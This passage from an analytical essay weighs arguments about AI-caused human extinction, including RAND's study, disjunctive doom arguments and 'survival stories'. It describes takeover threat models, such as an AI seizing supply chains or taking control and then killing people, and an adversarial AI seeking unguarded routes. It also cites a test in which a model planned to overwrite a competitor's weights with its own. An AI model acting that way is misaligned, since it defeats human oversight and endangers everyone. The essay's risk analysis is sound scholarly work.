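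The list being short matters more for another of the team's conclusions, that extinction would not happen unless somebody intended it. The team reasoned that nobody could heat the planet this much by accident, because they would have to hide the work from human observers. But the AI in Bostock's scenario already controls the supply chain, so it may not need to hide.

The report restricts this conclusion to "the three scenarios examined in this study". Vermeer is less careful in Scientific American, where he lists four things an AI would need in order to wipe out humanity:

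- the objective of causing extinction
- control of key physical systems
- the ability to persuade people to help it and hide what it is doing
- the ability to keep running without people

He says that an AI lacking any of the four would fail. That may be true of the three routes RAND studied, but an AI that overheats the planet as a by-product doesn't need the first of the four.

The team recognises that an attacker could combine routes. According to the passages in The Sociable, a disease might not have to kill more than 99 percent of people if nuclear strikes then hit the places where survivors gathered. A small surviving population would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. So showing that neither nuclear weapons nor a disease alone could kill everyone doesn't show that the two together couldn't. Vermeer also mentions that some people expect a superintelligence to use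 nanotechnology, but he doesn't assess the idea.

The Existential Risk Observatory (2025), in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, objects that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would keep to these three routes. It also argues that an AI could take control first and kill people later. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. Once in control, an AI could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

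One commenter defended RAND's narrow scope and said a critic should start with a counterexample. The reply was that whoever controls a population can order one part of it to kill the rest, and that past genocides needed little technology.

The Observatory has identified a route to extinction that RAND missed. Much of the difficulty of causing extinction in RAND's disease scenario comes from people who isolate themselves, and isolation would be harder under a government that was hunting them. But the Observatory says only that extinction could follow "if desired". It doesn't explain why an AI that already ruled humanity would want extinction, so it hasn't shown that this route is probable.

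### How much a failed search shows

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied to Bostock that when a limited search for examples finds none, a Bayesian should lower the probability that any exist, whatever label Bostock gives the argument. Shah regards such a search as moderate but not overwhelming evidence. Applying the same reasoning to Bostock's own post, Shah had expected a search for bad arguments of this kind to find stronger examples, and took their absence as a sign that people make the mistake less often than Shah had thought.

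Shah is right that a failed search is some evidence, but its strength depends on coverage. A forecaster who moved from the experts' 3 percent to the superforecasters' 0.38 percent only by ruling out routes would need coverage of about 88 percent. An engineer could reasonably claim that much coverage for faults in a familiar pump, but it is much harder to justify for the actions of a machine more capable than any that exists.

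Another commenter suggested that if someone gives each of 200 statements in a field a probability of 0.5 percent and about one turns out to be true, their searches in that field are probably good enough. Nobody can run this test on human extinction, but the questions about AI progress are a rough substitute, and the superforecasters did badly on them.

However, a forecaster can also reach a low figure by starting from a low figure. Someone who began at 1 percent, perhaps because no technology has ever come close to killing everybody, would need coverage of only about 62 percent to reach 0.38 percent. A critic therefore can't tell from the final number how much the forecaster relied on the list.

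The researcher David Manheim argued that listing the ways something could go wrong usually works, but that it fails against an adversary, who will turn to whichever route is still open.

Suppose ten roads lead out of a town and the police watch nine of them. A tourist who picks a road at random has a 90 percent chance of taking a watched one, so if the police see nobody, he is probably still in town. A smuggler who knows where the police are will take the tenth road, so the police can't tell whether he has left by watching the other nine.

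This is the best reason to distrust a short list of ways AI might kill everyone, because an AI that wanted to would look for a route people had failed to block. But it would still have to find one, and some obstacles may block every route, as when all ten roads depend on the same bridge and it is down. The argument also gives little support to Bostock's own example, in which the AI heats the planet as a by-product rather than because people left that route unguarded. That AI might still act as an adversary earlier on, when people try to stop it taking over the supply chain.

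Bostock concedes that accusing an argument of "exhaustive free association" is "a rather general counter-argument". Like the bad-lot objection, it can be raised against any list that nobody has proved complete. If it always succeeded, a man who finds his front door unlocked could never conclude that he forgot to lock it. The critic therefore needs some reason to think that the missing options are probable.

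We have reason to think a list is incomplete if an adversary is involved or if similar lists have often missed things. One commenter imagined a police officer who has caught all the known murderers, is watching all the suspected ones, and predicts no murders next year. We know he is wrong, even without naming next year's murderers, because many murderers are people the police had no reason to suspect. We have no such record for human extinction.

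A list may also contain the wrong kind of thing. A commenter on Bostock's post pointed out that pandemics, nuclear war and chemical weapons are disasters people already know about. The commenter proposed instead listing what humans need to live, such as farmland, clean water and breathable air, and asking whether AI could take each one away. AI might, for instance, outbid people for farmland and build data centres on it. Unlike some classifications of AI catastrophe, such a list isn't exhaustive by construction, but it would have led directly to the overheated atmosphere.

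Even a good example of a missing route may not change the estimate much. The superforecasters didn't rule out extinction, and 0.38 percent already leaves some room for routes they hadn't thought of. To show that the figure is too low, Bostock would have to argue that those routes deserve a higher probability. Extinction through an overheated atmosphere can't be more probable than an AI taking over the entire supply chain, so a forecaster who thinks such a takeover is almost impossible can add the route to the list and keep nearly the same estimate.

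## Do arguments that AI will destroy humanity rest on incomplete lists?

People who expect AI to destroy humanity use lists in two ways. Some list routes to catastrophe and argue that humanity will probably follow at least one of them. This is a disjunctive argument, like the one about the bank, so leaving out a route only makes it understate the danger. Others list the ways humanity could survive and argue that none is reliable. This is an argument by elimination, so leaving out a way to survive makes it overstate the danger.

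### Many ways to fail

Nate Soares ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studies AI risk, when he wrote *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022). He argued that humanity will survive only if an unlikely chain of events occurs, and he put the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90 percent. He was replying to people who thought his prediction of catastrophe depended on such a chain.

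His list of things that have to go right covers the state of the world, the technical work and the organisation that builds the first AGI. For example, that organisation must have enough time to make its system safe. Researchers must notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and managers must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones.

Suppose there are three such conditions, each with an independent 50 percent chance of being met. The chance that all three are met is 12.5 percent, so the chance of ruin is 87.5 percent.

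But each entry on Soares's list depends on a small argument by elimination, because something has to go right only if humanity can't survive without it. If a good enough technical solution would make up for a careless organisation, then carelessness alone wouldn't lead to ruin. Soares concedes that some of his conditions trade off in this way. He also mentions that humanity could avoid the whole list if people learn to copy human brains in software before anyone builds AGI. He is pessimistic about that too, but says it sets a minimum for the chance of survival.

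The conditions may also be correlated. If all three depend on the same thing, the chance of ruin in the example is 50 percent. Soares accepts that his conditions are correlated and attributes this to humanity's general competence, which he rates low after watching the American government's response to COVID-19. Much of his confidence therefore depends on that one judgment. Someone who expects governments and companies to handle AGI much better can doubt most of his conditions.

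A commenter called titotal pointed out that every route on Soares's list also depends on the assumption that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity, which Soares hadn't stated as a premise. Rob Bensinger, who edited the post, replied that human brains evolved with almost no selection for scientific ability, and that the program AlphaGo Zero overtook 2,500 years of human thinking about the game of Go after about three days of playing against itself.

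MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) supports part of this assumption with another disjunctive argument. An AI that can do science could have several advantages over people, such as speed or mathematical ability, and any one of these might be enough for it to quickly outperform people. But defeating people would take more than outperforming them at science, so titotal's objection still applies.

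A critic can also attack the routes one at a time, or argue that the length of the list has inflated the total.

### The charge that nothing could refute it

Critics often complain that disjunctive arguments for catastrophe can't be refuted, because a new route appears whenever someone closes an old one. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu call *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Soares and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, unfalsifiable. They say that the AI safety community offers critics no standard argument to respond to, and that the book lacks the evidence its title leads readers to expect.

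Evidence can weaken an argument that lists several routes without refuting the whole argument. The head of security at the bankgave burglary a probability of 49 percent, based on three routes. If her colleague shows that the tunnel is impossible, the two remaining routes give 1 − 0.8², or 36 percent, which is 13 points lower.

If she thinks of a fourth route and returns to 49 percent, her colleague should ask for evidence that the new route is as good as the tunnel was. If she does this every time he closes a route, he can fairly conclude that her estimate never depended on the list. She has a good answer only if she had already set aside some probability for unnamed routes, and then naming one shouldn't raise her total by much.

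Some critics go further and treat safety as the default until somebody refutes it. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2017) describes a seminar at which two speakers argued that people may believe humans can't build a superintelligent AI until someone builds one, much as they may believe all swans are white until someone produces a swan of another colour. Häggström replies that neither this hypothesis nor its opposite is obviously more plausible at the start, so the burden of proof should be the same for both. His rule is better, particularly when the refuting observation would be the dangerous event itself.

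### Four survival stories

*AI Survival Stories* (2025), by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, starts from an argument with two premises. The first is that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and the second is that if they do, they will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, at least one premise must be false. The paper describes two ways for each premise to fail, which it calls survival stories, and raises a challenge to each story.

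| Survival story | Why humanity survives | Main challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful | Progress has been fast, and AI attracts a great deal of money and talent |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | Developers are in a race, so a ban needs worldwide agreement |
| Alignment | Powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity | AI will compete with people for resources and resist their control |
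| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable AI that wants to destroy humanity | Every safety method can fail, and small risks add up |

They use "destroy" to cover extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They also consider the next few thousand years. Their figures therefore aren't directly comparable with the superforecasters' estimates of extinction by 2100.

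The long period matters most for oversight. Suppose oversight keeps the risk of destruction to 0.1 percent a year. Over 3,000 years, the chance that it fails at least once is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. To survive that long, people would have to keep reducing the risk. But Cappelen and colleagues expect developers to respond to any gain in safety by building more powerful AI.

The length of the period also weakens some familiar reasons for optimism. A shortage of training data, for instance, might hold AI back for decades, but it is less likely to do so for millennia.

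To calculate the probability of destruction, Cappelen and colleagues multiply the chances that each story fails, given that the earlier ones have failed:

P(destruction) = P(technical plateau fails) × P(cultural plateau fails, given that) × P(alignment fails, given both) × P(oversight fails, given all three)

The formula doesn't assume that the survival stories are independent, because each probability takes the earlier failures into account. The paper applies the formula to several imaginary people. The last column below adds a fifth survival story with a 50 percent chance of working when the other four have failed.

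| | Technical | Cultural | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction | With a fifth story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% | 0.005% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% | 3.1% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% | 10.8% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% | 23.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% | 32.8% |

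Cappelen and colleagues don't adopt any one row. They reject the strong optimist's numbers as unreasonable given the challenges, and conclude that the chance of destruction is significant, "say at least 5%". Even someone who gives the two plateaus a combined chance of 80 percent needs a 75 percent chance that alignment or oversight will work to bring the risk down to 5 percent, since 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05.

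A critic can resist this conclusion by arguing that a listed story is more probable. In *Defending Alignment*, Rory Svarc objects that conflicting goals needn't lead to destruction, since states have conflicting goals and seek power but don't generally try to wipe each other out. Cappelen and colleagues reply that states deter one another because their strength is comparable, while people may have no way to deter a vastly more powerful AI. They also point to tests in which leading models behaved badly, including one where a model planned to replace a competitor's weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) with its own. If Svarc persuaded the moderate optimist to raise the probability of alignment from 50 to 80 percent, the chance of destruction would fall from 6.25 to 2.5 percent without any new story.

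### Is there a fifth story?

The introduction to *AI Survival Stories* calls the four stories the "main paths" to survival, but the calculation assumes there are no others. Near the end, Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge assuming that the four "exhaust the opportunities for salvation from AI". They suggest that a reader could add "other survival stories", but see no obvious reason why this would vindicate the strong optimist.

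The first division is complete, because AI either becomes extremely powerful or it doesn't, and if it does, it either destroys humanity or it doesn't. The four stories give reasons for these outcomes, but other reasons are logically possible.

The list may leave out a lack of funding. Investors might stop paying for larger systems long before any scientific barrier stopped progress, and without anyone passing a ban. According to a footnote in the published version, a shortage of funding can be counted under either plateau, and the challenges to the plateaus still apply. They apply only in part, because a ban needs worldwide agreement and a loss of interest among investors doesn't. A better reason to discount this possibility is that money would have to stay scarce, or computing expensive, for thousands of years. It would deserve more weight in a forecast for this century.

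Cappelen and colleagues themselves discuss several stranger cases. Aliens might intervene, people might merge with AI, or AI might try to destroy humanity and fail every time by luck. They count alien intervention as a special case of oversight and merging as one of alignment. They leave luck outside the four stories, but point out that humanity would have to be lucky again and again.

Rival AI systems are a more serious candidate for an unlisted option. In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, Leonard Dung imagines many superhuman AIs that don't share human goals and that humans don't control. None can take over, because the others would stop it. Cappelen and colleagues had treated this as an unusual form of oversight, but they define oversight as people detecting and disabling dangerous systems, and here people do neither. Dung compares this scenario to the present,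 when no individual is strong enough to destroy humanity and large groups struggle to coordinate.

In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept rival AIs as a fifth story and give a simple model in which rivalry helps. Suppose any superintelligent AI has a 50 percent chance of being aligned. If there is only one, humanity has a 50 percent chance of surviving. If there are many and they bargain, the aligned half should secure about half the resources, and humanity survives. But the AIs might fight instead, the hostile ones might find it easy to kill people, or alignment might make AIs weaker. The balance between them would also have to last, so this story has some of the same problems as oversight.

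A fifth story reduces every estimate by the same proportion. If it has probability q of working when the others have failed, the new probability of destruction is the old one multiplied by 1 − q. A 20 percent chance of working would lower the moderate optimist's estimate from 6.25 to 5 percent. Lowering the pessimist's estimate to 5 percent would take a fifth story with a 92 percent chance of working.

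Dung concludes that the method gives only an upper bound on the probability of destruction. Cappelen and colleagues agree, but expect it to overestimate only slightly. They compare themselves to a host who estimates how likely a friend is to come to a party by considering what might keep the friend away, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter. If the friend doesn't come, the reason is probably one the host considered.

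This is a claim about coverage, here the probability that, if humanity survives, it does so by one of the four stories. Even high coverage doesn't protect a low estimate of destruction. Suppose coverage is 95 percent:

- cultural plateau fan: the four stories give a 52.1 percent chance of survival, so the total is 52.1 / 0.95 ≈ 54.9 percent, and destruction falls from 47.9 to 45.1 percent
- moderate optimist: the four stories give 93.75 percent, so the total is 93.75 / 0.95 ≈ 98.7 percent, and destruction falls from 6.25 to 1.3 percent

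The same coverage hardly changes the first estimate but removes most of the second, so a missing story weakens the claim of "at least 5%" more than it weakens the higher figures. But for the moderate optimist's estimate to fall to 1.3 percent, humanity would have to survive through one of the missing stories about four times in five after the other four had failed. That is a high success rate to expect from rival AIs, scarce money and luck.

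Adding a catch-all would complete the list, but Dung argues that this doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can estimate the probability of stories they haven't thought of. Stretching "oversight" to include rival AIs doesn't help either if the person estimating its probability never considered them. He recommends also adding up the probabilities of particular routes to destruction, which gives a lower bound, and placing the answer between that bound and the estimate from the list.

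This is sensible, but each figure is a bound only if the probabilities behind it are right. People who overestimate small risks could produce a "lower bound" that is too high. Dung notes that a lower bound above the upper bound would show that at least one of them was wrong.

The argument's starting assumption also matters. Kate Vredenburgh, in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), describes the method as assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then looking for ways humanity could be saved. Anything missing from the list then counts as destruction, whereas it would count as safety if a forecaster assumed survival and looked for ways humanity could die.

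### A list that is complete by construction

Some writers on AI risk avoid the problem by classifying catastrophes so that nothing can fall outside the list. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) divide "omnicide", the killing of all or almost all humans, into five classes. One class is for omnicides that nobody intended, and the other four are for those intended by a state, another institution, individuals or the AI itself. They say that every omnicide belongs to at least one class.

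The first question has only two answers, so it leaves nothing out. The classes of intentional killing are almost as certain to cover every case. Critch and Tsimerman describe the "individuals" as a relatively small group, which seems to omit a large movement with no organisation, but a broader definition would include it.

The list's completeness depends on the unintentional class, which contains every possible accident and side effect. Critch and Tsimerman give an example in which machines come to dominate the economy, covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food, and most people starve. A critic who refuted this story would rule out only one member of the class. Bostock's overheated atmosphere is another member, and so is every by-product nobody has thought of, so we cannot tell how probable the class is just from knowing that it exists.

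Critch and Tsimerman want to answer people who ask how AI could possibly kill everyone. One plausible story in each class is enough for that purpose, and they don't estimate probabilities. Their list is complete only for killings. They leave out extinction through infertility or falling birth rates, and apologise in case the omission is a mistake.

Critch and Russell (2023) warned in *TASRA*, an earlier classification of harms to society, that a complete list can be useless, such as one that divides all disasters into those that happen on a prime-numbered day of the month and those that don't. They classified harms by who was responsible, because that suggests where to look for new risks and whom to regulate. Their first class, harms for which no single group is responsible, is also a hedge in case the other five miss something.

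### The tool AI objection

In his 2012 essay *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (MIRI's name at the time), Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that the institute's warnings left out an option. He said they concerned AI that acts as an agent, carrying out its own plans, and neglected AI that works as a tool. Google Maps, for example, works out a route and shows it to the driver, who decides whether to take it. Karnofsky suggested that a much more capable AI could do the same for any problem, recommending actions and explaining them without carrying them out.

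Yudkowsky replied that year that such a tool might still be dangerous. A plan for curing a disease has countless consequences, and the AI would have to work out which ones people needed to hear about. People could approve a disastrous plan because they didn't understand it. He also said that many people had a favourite safe design that seemed obvious to them, and that tool AI was only one of these. That may explain why the institute hadn't discussed it, but an argument by elimination has to deal with every plausible option.

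A different reply was that people would choose to build agents. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argued that agents would outcompete tools, because waiting for human approval is slow and because a system learns better when it can choose its own actions. Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) also lists economic value among the reasons to expect AI that pursues goals, although its purpose is to find gaps in the argument that AI will cause a catastrophe.

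Karnofsky was right that AI could be built as a tool. The chatbots that made AI popular mostly answered questions and left people to act on the answers. But developers soon let the same kind of model browse the web, run code and complete long tasks without asking permission at each step.

*AI Survival Stories* counts AI with no goals of its own as a possible form of alignment. Cappelen and colleagues argue that if AI turned out to be harmless but of little use to its developers, they would go back to building something they could exploit. The move from chatbots to agents fits that prediction, though it doesn't show that the agents will destroy anyone. Limiting AI to tools would now require developers to give up agents they already sell, probably under a worldwide ban, so this option faces much the same challenge as a cultural plateau.
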